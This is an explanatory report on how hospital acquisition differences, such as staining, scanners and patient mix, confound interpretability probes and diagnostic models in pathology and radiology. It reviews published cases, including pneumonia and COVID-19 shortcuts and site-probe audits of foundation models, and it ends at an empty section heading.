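# Do interpretability probes find real concepts or hidden acquisition-site confounders? Auditing medical image models

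## What a probe measures and how the hospital gets into the image

Medical image models are neural networks that take an image, such as a brain scan or a microscope slide of a tumour, and return a diagnosis, a risk score or a general numerical description. Inside the model, the image becomes long lists of unlabelled numbers, called activations. To find out what these numbers represent, researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict *concepts* from them. A concept is a property that people have a name for, such as tumour grade, the presence of immune cells or the patient's sex. If a probe predicts a concept well, it is natural to conclude that the model represents that concept.

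That conclusion can be wrong, because images differ between hospitals. Each hospital cuts, stains and scans tissue a little differently and treats a different mix of patients. If the concept is more common at one hospital than at another, a probe can score well by detecting the hospital. This report is about how to tell whether a probe or an intervention on a medical image model succeeds because of the biology or because of the *acquisition site*, the hospital or centre that produced the image.

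### From tissue to image file

During surgery, heat from cautery and pressure from instruments can damage the tissue that will appear in a pathology image. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory guide for computer scientists, also describes the marks left by every later step. Staff fix the sample by soaking it in a formaldehyde solution, which cross-links its proteins and stops decay; too little fixation distorts the cells. A pathologist picks the pieces to examine and may ink their margins, and the ink stays visible in the image. Technicians then dehydrate the pieces, embed them in paraffin wax and cut sections 2 to 5 micrometres thick, which sometimes fold.

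The difference between 2 and 5 micrometres matters. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) cut 16 normal thyroid samples at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 micrometres, using the same technician, cutting machine, staining batch and scanner throughout. Thicker sections were darker and had more contrast, and their cell nuclei had a more uniform texture. The nuclei also measured larger as thickness rose to 4 micrometres. Pathologists grade many tumours partly by how large and dark the nuclei are, so a laboratory that routinely cuts thick sections could alter the features used for grading.

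Unstained tissue sections are almost transparent, so laboratories routinely stain them with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turns nuclei blue-purple and the surrounding material pink. The exact shades depend on the stain recipe, the age of the reagents and the staining time. In *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024) measured this with a film that takes up the dyes, and found that its absorbance rose linearly with staining time between 15 seconds and 6 minutes (r = 0.99). They also ran the film through three staining machines of the same model, in one laboratory and on the same protocol. Over five days, the standard deviation on each machine was between 23% and 30% of the mean, though the variation was statistically significant on only one of the three. The *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED)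 Project* also lists pathologists' preferences for the balance of the two dyes among the likely causes of variation.

Staining alone can make slides from different laboratories look different. In *Staining normalization in histopathology* (Khan, Härkönen and colleagues, 2026), 66 laboratories in 11 countries applied their routine H&E stain to sections from the same blocks of skin, kidney and colon, and a single scanner digitised all the slides. The colours varied drastically, although the tissue was nearly identical. But each laboratory stained only one slide, so the comparison cannot separate lasting differences between laboratories from day-to-day variation in staining. The five-day readings from Dunn and colleagues suggest that this daily variation may be considerable.

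The scanner also affects the image. Its lens limits how much detail it can resolve, and its sensor determines how much tissue each pixel covers, so two scanners that both work at 40× magnification can produce images at 0.5 and 0.25 micrometres per pixel. Light source, sensor and white balance give each device a colour profile, as Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues (2026) note in *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*. Scanners that photograph the slide in squares can leave seams where the squares meet, while those that scan it line by line can leave bands.

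A slide image can exceed 100,000 by 100,000 pixels and 10 gigabytes, so most systems then store it with lossy JPEG or JPEG2000 compression. This degrades fine structure, according to *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*. Manufacturers' file formats also use different compression schemes.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) also leaves traces of the hospital in the image. The scanner records radio signals from the body, and software reconstructs an image from them. Magnet strength, receiver coils, the timing of the radio pulses and the manufacturer's software all affect contrast, noise and sharpness. Brightness in an ordinary structural brain scan also has no fixed physical unit, so the same tissue can have different values on two machines. *Subtle Data Crimes* (2021) examines JPEG compression and zero-padding, two hidden processing steps in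 stored MRI data. Zero-padding fills in unmeasured signal with zeros to give a finer pixel grid. The paper's concern is that such steps make image-reconstruction algorithms look better than they are. For a probe, the danger is that any step one centre applies and another omits becomes part of the centre's *site signature*, the pattern that reveals where an image came from.

### Equipment and patients under one label

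Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, count biological differences between patients as part of a site's signature, alongside fixation, staining and scanning. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour slides and molecular data from many hospitals. Among its breast-cancer patients, all the demographic characteristics they compared varied significantly between hospitals, as did hormone-receptor status and three-year progression.

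Differences between patients can also affect the technical quality of the slides. *How to learn with intentional mistakes* compares two hospitals in TCGA's ovarian-cancer collection, one of which had significantly younger patients who lived longer. Ovarian tissue gains collagen and loses elastin with age, which changes how it cuts and might cause more cracks and uneven sections. If a probe picked up on those cracks, its signal could not be classed as purely technical or purely biological.

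An auditor could test the scanner, the stain recipe and the patient mix separately if each were recorded, but the records are sparse. Sultana and colleagues reviewed 28 datasets of cervical-cell images and found that only two (7.1%) described the staining protocol in enough detail, while 60.7% did not report the image file format. The best label available is often the hospital's name, which stands in for all of these factors together.

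### Embeddings, probes and concept directions

An *embedding* is the vector of numbers that a model produces for an image. Whole pathology slides are too large for most models, so software cuts them into small tiles and the model produces an embedding for each tile. These embeddings now come mostly from *foundation models*, which are large networks trained on many unlabelled images. Researchers then reuse these models, often "frozen", meaning without further training.

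Much of the imaging chain's effect on an image remains in the embedding. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) studied 480 tissue regions, each scanned on five devices. For one encoder, switching from the reference scanner to another moved a region's embedding by an average of 18.7 units. Each of the 384 coordinates has a variance of about 1 on this scale, so two unrelated regions on the reference scanner would lie roughly 28 units apart (the square root of 2 × 384). Changing the scanner therefore moved the embedding about two-thirds as far as changing the tissue would.

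In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to group lymph-node tiles from five Dutch centres by the similarity of their embeddings from one foundation model, Phikon-v2. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups matched the centres at 0.46 and the presence of metastatic tumour at 0.00. Tiles from three centres with the same scanner model merged into one cloud, which suggests that the scanner accounts for a large part of the differences between centres. The embeddings may still encode tumour despite the score of 0.00, because clustering follows the largest differences between vectors and a trained classifier can find smaller ones.

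A *linear probe* is such a classifier. For a yes-or-no concept it computes

p = σ(w · z + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

where z is the embedding, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training changes only w and b. It usually minimises the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over labelled images, with y = 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent. For a quantity such as age, the probe drops σ and fits w · z + b by regression. If the labels are hospitals instead of concepts, the same recipe gives a *site probe*.

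Information is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that claims about decodability are well defined only for a given model, layer, concept definition and dataset. One of their examples is a network that learned the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished white stones from black ones with 62% to 75% accuracy, whereas probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. For medical images, the dataset needs particular attention because it determines how strongly the concept correlates with the hospital.

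A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a direction in activation space meant to represent a concept. Researchers often estimate it as the weight vector w of a linear classifier that separates images with the concept from images without it. Another common method is to take the average embedding of images with the concept and subtract the average embedding of images without it. Researchers use the direction to score new images or to shift a model's activations towards "more" or "less" of the concept.

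Two measures of probe performance recur. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of concept-positive images and the share of concept-negative images that the probe classifies correctly. A probe that always gives the same answer therefore scores 0.5, however common the concept is. *AUROC* is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

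### A probe that learned only the hospital

Suppose hospitals A and B supply 1,000 tiles each, and the concept is present in 800 of A's tiles and 200 of B's. A probe that has learned nothing about tissue could give every tile from A the same high score and every tile from B the same low one. It would correctly classify A's 800 positives and B's 800 negatives, or 1,600 of 2,000 tiles, for an accuracy of 80%.

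The AUROC comes from comparing each of the 1,000 positives with each of the 1,000 negatives, a million pairs in all:

- In 640,000 pairs the positive tile is from A and the negative from B. The probe ranks all of them correctly.
- In 320,000 pairs both tiles are from the same hospital. All are ties and count half, which adds 160,000.
- In 40,000 pairs the positive is from B and the negative from A. The probe gets all of them wrong.

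The total is 800,000 out of a million, an AUROC of 0.80. A detector of the real concept that ranked positives above negatives 80% of the time, whichever hospitals the tiles came from, would have the same pooled AUROC.

| Tiles tested | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B pooled | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A alone | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B alone | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New hospital, concept in half the tiles | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

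Accuracy stays at 80% within each hospital because the probe always outputs "yes" at A, where 80% of tiles contain the concept, and always outputs "no" at B, where 80% don't. An auditor who split the results by hospital but looked only at accuracy would miss the problem. At a new hospital, the probe can't distinguish tiles that contain the concept from tiles that don't. If the new scanner resembles A's, the probe labels every tile "yes", and its accuracy equals the share of tiles that contain the concept.

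In this example the hospital is a *confounder*, a variable linked to both the image and the concept label, so a model or probe that detects the hospital can appear to detect the concept. A confounder becomes a *shortcut* when a model or probe relies on it because it predicted the label in training. Howard and colleagues compare this to a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Confounding is a property of the data, and a probe trained on confounded data does not necessarily rely on the confounder.

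It will often take some of it, however, and simple algebra shows how much can leak into a CAV. Let s be the shift in the embedding between hospital B and hospital A, and let c be the shift that the concept itself produces, and assume that the two shifts simply add. Of the positive tiles, 80% come from A; of the negative tiles, 20% do. The difference between the two averages is then

CAV = c + (0.8 − 0.2) s = c + 0.6 s.

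If the model does not represent the concept, c is zero and the CAV points entirely along the hospital direction, yet it still has a respectable AUROC. If s is three times as long as c and at right angles to it, the CAV is 61 degrees from the concept direction and only 29 degrees from the hospital direction. The hospital term vanishes if the same fraction of images from each hospital contain the concept.

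### Four claims that need different evidence

"The model has learned the hospital" can mean at least four things.

One possible meaning is that the images contain information about the site. Images alone can establish this, without the model under audit. The slides from 66 laboratories do so for staining. Howard and colleagues did so for a whole collection, TCGA, by training a network to identify the hospital from pixels.

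Saying that a model encodes the hospital can mean that the hospital is decodable from the model's embeddings. Pixel statistics can't show this, because a model may discard some of what its input contains. The evidence has to be a probe that correctly identifies the hospital from the embeddings of patients who were not in the probe's training data.

A third meaning is that the concept probe relies on information about the site. Even a perfect site probe cannot show this, because knowing the hospital doesn't help predict a concept that is equally common at every hospital. To test for it, we can measure how well the concept probe performs when the hospital no longer predicts the concept, whether within each hospital, at a hospital absent from training, or on the same tissue imaged by two scanners.

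Finally, the phrase can mean that the model's prediction uses the site. No probe result can establish this, because the auditor trained the probe and it plays no part in the model's prediction. Information counts as used only if changing it inside the model changes the output, so the evidence has to come from an intervention. Activation patching, for example, replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and measures the change in output. Conan (2025), in *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*, groups it with methods for finding what a model relies on, separate from methods for finding what it encodes.

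This last claim is not meaningful for a frozen foundation model until someone attaches a classifier, because the model returns only an embedding and there is no diagnosis to test. Any downstream model does inherit the centre, scanner and stain information in the embeddings, as *HERO* (2026) warns, but whether the attached classifier uses it depends on the classifier's training data. A classifier trained on the 2,000 tiles above could reach 80% accuracy from the hospital alone.

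## Documented cases in which models read the hospital

Much of the evidence for site signatures in pathology comes from TCGA, because many hospitals contributed slides to it and many research groups use those slides to train and test models. For each of six common cancers, Howard and colleagues first compared patients between the hospitals that had submitted at least 20 slides. Tumour stage differed significantly between hospitals in all six. In breast cancer, molecular subtype, immune subtype and mutations in the gene TP53 also differed, and only two hospitals had a majority of patients whose disease progressed within three years. In head and neck cancer, hospitals differed in the share of tumours infected with human papillomavirus. Researchers train models to predict properties like these from tissue, so a model could predict any of them partly by recognising the hospital.

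### Telling hospitals apart from the slide

Howard and colleagues tested how well a network could identify the hospital from tiles of tumour tissue. They split each hospital's slides across three folds, trained the network on two and tested it on the third. They computed an AUROC for distinguishing each hospital's slides from all the others, then averaged across hospitals. Across the six cancers, this average ranged from 0.964 in squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 in clear cell kidney cancer. The averages stayed above 0.85 with every stain normalisation method they applied.

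A second network predicted the hospital from the patients' clinical characteristics alone, with an average AUROC of 0.623. If the image network had worked by inferring those characteristics from the tissue, the clinical network should have matched it. In squamous cell lung cancer, the clinical network scored 0.511, barely above chance, while the image network scored 0.964. Something other than the recorded differences between patients must distinguish the slides, and the obvious candidates are preparation and scanning.

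Clinical records are brief and leave out much of what is in the tissue, such as the amount of scarring around a tumour. Any unrecorded biology that differs between hospitals widens the gap between the two networks, just as staining and scanning do. We also can't use the gap to determine how much of the acquisition signal comes from the stain, the scanner or the file compression.

Howard and colleagues therefore simulated a site using slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. They trained networks to pick out 23 target slides from a group of 69, and varied two properties of the targets. The first was the share of tumours that lacked the oestrogen receptor, a biological feature that networks can detect well from tissue. The second was a slight stain shift, an increase of up to 5% in hue, saturation and brightness. Without the stain shift, the networks found the targets more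 easily as more of them lacked the receptor. When every target had the shift, the AUROC was 1.00, and the share lacking the receptor no longer had a consistent effect.

A small change in colour is thus enough for near-perfect site detection. Real hospitals may still differ in other ways, since the simulation compared only one biological property with one invented stain shift. In the real slides, texture measures varied between hospitals even more than colour measures, and Howard and colleagues acknowledge that differences in JPEG compression may accompany differences in stain. Whatever its source, the signal affected other predictions. When they put all of a hospital's slides in either the training data or the test data, performance fell for most of the clinical and molecular features they tested.

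### Site information in features trained for other tasks

Howard's network was trained to recognise hospitals. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) looked for hospital information in networks trained for other purposes. They used 8,579 TCGA slides from 141 institutions and two networks with the same architecture. DenseNet121 was trained to classify everyday photographs, and KimiaNet to classify 30 cancer types from TCGA slides. Each network turned a patch of tissue into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The researchers then trained a nonlinear site probe, a small classifier with two hidden layers, to predict the institution from these vectors.

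The team reported the 24 largest contributors separately, because they supplied 74% of the slides and could have dominated the result.

| Source of the features | Accuracy, 24 largest contributors | Accuracy, remaining institutions |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, trained on everyday photographs | 70% | 53% |
| KimiaNet, trained on TCGA cancer types | 86% | 75% |

Random guessing among 24 institutions of equal size would be right about 4% of the time, whereas the features from a network trained without any slides were enough to identify the hospital in most cases. Slides from one contributor, Indivumed, could be recognised almost perfectly, perhaps because they have a similar purple tone whatever the organ. Today's foundation models are much larger than either network, but Filiot and colleagues saw clustering by centre in Phikon-v2, which suggests that size has not removed the problem.

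KimiaNet's features might distinguish institutions better only because they separate cancer types better, since 57 institutions supplied only one type of cancer. To check this, Dehkharghanian and colleagues repeated the comparison within each cancer type. KimiaNet's features still did better in every one, by 14% on average. They conclude that KimiaNet had learned to recognise institutions as a shortcut to the cancer type.

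The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. A probe can decode the site from KimiaNet's features, and more accurately than from DenseNet121's, but nobody altered the site signal to see whether KimiaNet's cancer predictions changed. Training on pathology slides might make a network more sensitive to stain and texture in general, whether or not it then relies on them. The probe also had an advantage with KimiaNet. *Bias reduction in representation of histopathology images using deep feature selection* (Asilian Bidgoli, Rahnamayan and colleagues, 2022) reports that KimiaNet's training set contained 7,126 TCGA slides, so it very probably included most of the slides used to test the site probe.

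The same work, by an overlapping team, offers some indirect evidence that the site information hurt performance. The team selected a subset of KimiaNet's features that revealed less about the institution, and this subset separated cancer types better than the full set, including on outside data. But KimiaNet cannot have relied on the hospital alone. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center supplied slides of 18 cancer types, so recognising its slides only narrows the list of possible diagnoses.

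The acquisition site can interfere with image search directly, without any further prediction step. A pathologist submits a slide, and the software returns the stored slides with the most similar features as examples of similar disease. Dehkharghanian and colleagues restricted each search to slides with the same diagnosis. Of 40 prostate cancer slides, 10 came from the University of Pittsburgh. They searched with each of those 10 and took the five nearest matches, for 50 results in all. Of these, 43 came from Pittsburgh, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance (the paper gives around 10). Some of those matches may reflect real similarity, if Pittsburgh's patients had tumours of similar grade, but a user looking to compare a difficult case with cases from elsewhere would mostly get slides from the same laboratory.

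### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The problem had appeared in radiology several years earlier. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of Indiana hospitals. The share of images labeled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in the Indiana network.

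Part of this difference was real, because most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Part of it also came from the labelling, because the software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's written reports counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Sites can therefore differ in what their labels mean, as well as in their machines and patients.

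Zech and colleagues trained one network to detect pneumonia on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two systems combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Networks trained only on Mount Sinai or only on NIH images scored 0.802 and 0.750, respectively, on held-out images from their own system, so combining the data hardly changed how well the network detected pneumonia within either system.

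As in the earlier example of hospitals A and B, the high pooled score came from comparisons between hospital systems. At the rates above, nearly three-quarters of the positive–negative pairs in the pooled test set compare a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia to an NIH image without it. After outside review, Zech and colleagues added a check that ignored the images and ranked each case only by its hospital's pneumonia rate, which scored 0.861.

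In Indiana, which had contributed no training images, the combined network scored 0.815, well below its internal score of 0.931. Information about the hospital had inflated the internal score, but the network was still useful in Indiana, where it did no worse than the single-system networks, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

The team drew five training cohorts to test whether unequal pneumonia rates caused the inflation. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5% of the 20,000 had pneumonia. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two systems.

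| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on the two training systems | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network appeared to perform better on the hospitals it was trained on as the difference between their pneumonia rates grew. When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores were similar. The fall in the Indiana column is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

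The team found this shortcut by comparing scores across hospitals and manipulating the training data. They also trained a separate network to name the hospital system, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. To this network they applied an explanation method, which is meant to show which parts of an image affect a network's output. The resulting heatmaps highlighted image corners and the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Much of the rest of the image also carried the signal. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions each identified the NIH with at least 95% confidence.

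If the pneumonia network used the tokens, a heatmap might have shown it. But it would probably not have revealed a site signal spread across the lungs, because anyone would expect a pneumonia detector to produce bright patches there.

The team found another shortcut within Mount Sinai. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in the test set came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned why the network could do this only when they looked through the images by eye. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text. For the purposes of an audit, a dataset from one hospital can therefore still contain more than one acquisition site.

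### COVID-19 and the source of the images

Mount Sinai and the NIH both had patients with and without pneumonia, but in many early COVID-19 datasets, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding. In the earlier formula for a concept direction, the hospital term would have full weight, c + (1 − 0)s, and no amount of such data could separate the disease from the source.

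They rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind from 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They also assembled a second dataset that looked safer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. But its negatives came from one hospital and its positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

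DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on either of two datasets did almost perfectly on held-out images from the same dataset, with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.992. On the other dataset they scored 0.70 and 0.76, losing about half of their apparent advantage over chance. The gap remained with simpler networks and with stricter labels, under which an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) independently found the same pattern of high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones.

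Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and colleagues found a drop in performance and then looked for its cause. They computed saliency maps, which score each pixel by its effect on the network's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the left–right markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. The team also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but they also added and removed markers and altered the image borders.

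Neither method measures how much a particular marker matters, so the researchers edited the images by hand. In one test, they swapped the markers between a COVID-positive X-ray and a negative one. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to roughly one in two. Out of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, no more than about four raised it as much. The probability for the positive image fell but stayed close to 99%, so the network was also relying on other features of that image. This edit comes closer to showing that a network uses site information than any of the TCGA results above.

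The saliency maps pointed to the markers, which are small, visible and easy to recognise as irrelevant. Without the external test, however, a reviewer would still have needed to examine many images and to know that the marker style differed between sources. Janizek warned in a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School that such a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many.

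Some shortcuts have no specific location in an image, so a saliency map cannot highlight them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks trained to respond only to differences in sharpness or contrast. If such a detector can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, a diagnostic model could use the same shortcut. The detectors found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset compiled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A clean result covers only sharpness and contrast, but researchers can run the check before training a diagnostic model.

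### Self-reported race, which measured confounders did not explain

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which radiologists generally believe is impossible. Networks trained on one collection of chest X-rays and tested on another had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98 for Asian, Black and White patients.

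This differs from the pneumonia and COVID-19 cases, where performance fell at new hospitals. The networks also still predicted race when the researchers restricted the data to one hospital location or one type of equipment. Zech's result for the two departments is a reason not to rely too heavily on the single-hospital test, but that test and the external scores together make local acquisition habits an unlikely explanation.

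Gichoya and colleagues then looked for patient characteristics that could stand in for race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and disease labels alone with at most 0.61. Models that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.64 to 0.65, while the image networks exceeded 0.95. The researchers concluded that these confounders do not account for the result.

The argument has the same form as Howard's comparison of images with clinical records, and the same weakness. A disease label might record that a patient has an enlarged heart, but not its exact size and shape, which the image shows. So even if the labels predict race poorly, a model could still predict it from finer differences in disease. One of the study's results is also consistent with a contribution from disease. Training on data in which the racial groups had equal disease distributions reduced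 the AUROC on one chest X-ray collection to 0.75, although some of the fall may be due to a smaller training set, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding images. However, models could still predict race with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95 among patients whose X-rays had no recorded abnormality, which suggests that disease isn't the whole explanation.

Explanation methods did not show how the networks predicted race. The saliency maps did not consistently identify any region, and AUROC was still at least 0.67 when the regions they did highlight were covered. In most cases, a network given one-ninth of the image did almost as well as one given the whole image. Networks could also predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The researchers found this ability by training networks to predict race directly, and saliency maps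 of a diagnostic model would not have suggested it.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reported different results for heart ultrasound. Networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race through known confounders. This need not conflict with the chest X-ray finding, because ultrasound videos of the heart and chest X-rays record different things. But an auditor can't assume that the explanation found for one type of image holds for another.

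A concept probe for a disease that is more common in one racial group may partly be detecting race, whichever image features turn out to reveal race.

### Why internal tests did not reveal the problem

In the pneumonia and COVID-19 cases, the site predicted the label, and the internal test images came from the same sources as the training images. The same is true of many models trained and tested on TCGA. A random split puts images from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so any association between site and label that the network uses in training also raises its test score.

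Adding more images from the same mix of hospitals does not fix this problem. Zech's pooled test set had 30,450 images, and the 95% confidence interval around the AUROC of 0.931 ran only from 0.927 to 0.936. The estimate was precise, but it measured performance on a mixture in which Mount Sinai's images were 28 times as likely as the NIH's to have a pneumonia label. Reporting each hospital's score separately would have revealed most of the inflation without requiring more images. This check was impossible for the first COVID-19 datasets because no source had both positive and negative images.

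Testing at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. Both of their datasets also contained differences in how patients were positioned. If two hospitals tend to X-ray their sickest patients from front to back, a network that detects the beam's direction will score well at both. Shortcuts of this sort may account for some of the networks' scores of 0.70 and 0.76 on the external test.

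## Measuring how strongly a model's embeddings encode the site

An auditor can check for the conditions behind these failures before training any concept probe. The auditor first counts how often the concept appears at each hospital in the audit dataset, then measures how strongly the model's embeddings encode the hospital by using a site probe and examining which images have embeddings close together.

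### Counting images by concept and site

The count is a table with a row for each site and a column for each value of the concept. For hospitals A and B in the earlier example, one row holds 800 positive and 200 negative tiles and the other 200 and 800. A statistic called Cramér's V summarises such a table on a scale from 0, where concept and site are independent, to 1, where they are completely dependent. For a two-by-two table it compares the products of the two diagonals:

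V = |800 × 800 − 200 × 200| / √(1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000) = 0.6,

where the numbers under the root are the row and column totals. The concept direction calculated earlier, c + 0.6 s, contained the same fraction of the hospital shift. The two figures agree because the hospitals are the same size and so are the two classes.

Empty cells need a separate check because a hospital with only positive or only negative images offers no comparison between the two. The first COVID-19 datasets had this problem. In TCGA, the labelling scheme alone can produce empty cells, since each tissue-source code stands for one institution and one cancer type (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, 2026). A table of cancer type against these codes therefore has one filled cell per code and a V of 1. An auditor has to merge the codes that belong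 to the same institution before counting.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, chose their data from a table of this kind. They needed each cancer to come from several centres and each centre to have contributed several cancers, so they chose five cancers (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five centres, with slides available for 20 of the 25 combinations. They took ten slides from each available combination and ten small image patches from each slide, for 2,000 patches in all.

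Knowing only the centre does not help predict the cancer type in this dataset. The best guess for each centre is right for 100 patches, or 500 across the five centres. Always guessing "breast" is also right for 500 patches.

### Training the site probe

De Jong and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on the embeddings of ten public foundation models to predict either the centre or the cancer. The centre probes had accuracies between about 0.93 and 0.993, whereas always guessing one of the largest centres would give 0.25. The centre was also easier to predict than the cancer. For the model UNI, for example, accuracy was 0.956 for the centre and 0.713 for the cancer.

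Part of that gap arises because a randomly chosen patch may contain no tissue that identifies the organ, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge, whereas the stain and the scanner affect every patch. The comparison does not mean that the models represent cancer poorly.

A site probe's score can also overstate how strongly the embeddings encode the site. If nine patches from a slide are in the training data, the probe can predict the tenth patch's centre from features specific to that slide. All of a patient's images should therefore stay on the same side of the split. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, cite earlier work in which mixing a patient's tiles across training and validation data inflated performance by up to 41%. An auditor can also run the site probe on a copy of the model with random weights to see how much of the score depends on what the model learned.

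Models with more accurate cancer probes also tended to have more accurate site probes, and de Jong and colleagues ask whether the cancer predictions use information about the site. With this design, that information alone could not have raised the cancer probes' accuracy. Embeddings that record more visual detail may make both cancer and site easier to predict.

### Nearest neighbours and the robustness index

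A trained site probe can pick out even a small difference between hospitals and ignore the rest of the embedding. Nearest neighbours better show how much the site affects the embedding as a whole. For each image, the auditor finds the k images with the most similar embeddings and checks whether they share its class or its hospital. Image-search tools rank slides in the same way, so the result also applies directly to what their users see.

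De Jong and colleagues condensed this into a *robustness index*. They set k to 50, measured similarity by the angle between embeddings, and calculated

R = (neighbours of the same class) / (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts summed over all images. If an image has on average 30 neighbours of its own class and 40 from its own centre, the index is 30/40 = 0.75. Above 1, neighbours match in biology more often than in centre.

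| Model | Robustness index (2025) | Site-probe accuracy | Cancer-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.993 | 0.830 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.987 | 0.829 |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.956 | 0.713 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.960 | 0.754 |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.932 | 0.727 |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.957 | 0.786 |

Virchow2 was the only one of the ten models with an index above 1. Yet a probe predicted the site more accurately from its embeddings than from those of its predecessor, Virchow, which had a lower index. (Both accuracies are for the shorter of two embedding formats.) So the site can be easy to decode from a model's embeddings without determining which images lie closest together.

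An index near 1 is ambiguous, because random embeddings would also score about 1 on these data. The five cancers have 500, 500, 400, 300 and 300 patches, and so do the five centres, so a random neighbour is as likely to match a patch's cancer as its centre. Readers also need the two probe accuracies to tell whether the embeddings encode cancer and centre both strongly and about equally, or encode neither.

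De Jong and colleagues also tested whether the centre contributed to mistakes. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common class among its nearest neighbours. For every misclassified patch, they took the neighbours that had voted for the wrong class and counted how many came from the patch's own centre. They ran this test only on breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, so the expected share by chance was one in five.

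The share of closest wrong-class neighbours that came from the same centre was higher in every model, and in Phikon-v2 it was more than 95%. The classifier usually mistook colon tissue for breast because the patch's embedding was close to those of breast tissue from the same centre.

This links the site to the errors of one kind of classifier. A linear probe could do better, since it can give little weight to the parts of the embedding that encode the site. De Jong and colleagues found that patches with site-related errors in the first classifier were also more often wrong under logistic regression. That is weaker evidence, because a patch with little recognisable tissue would be difficult for both classifiers.

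### PathoROB and its revised index

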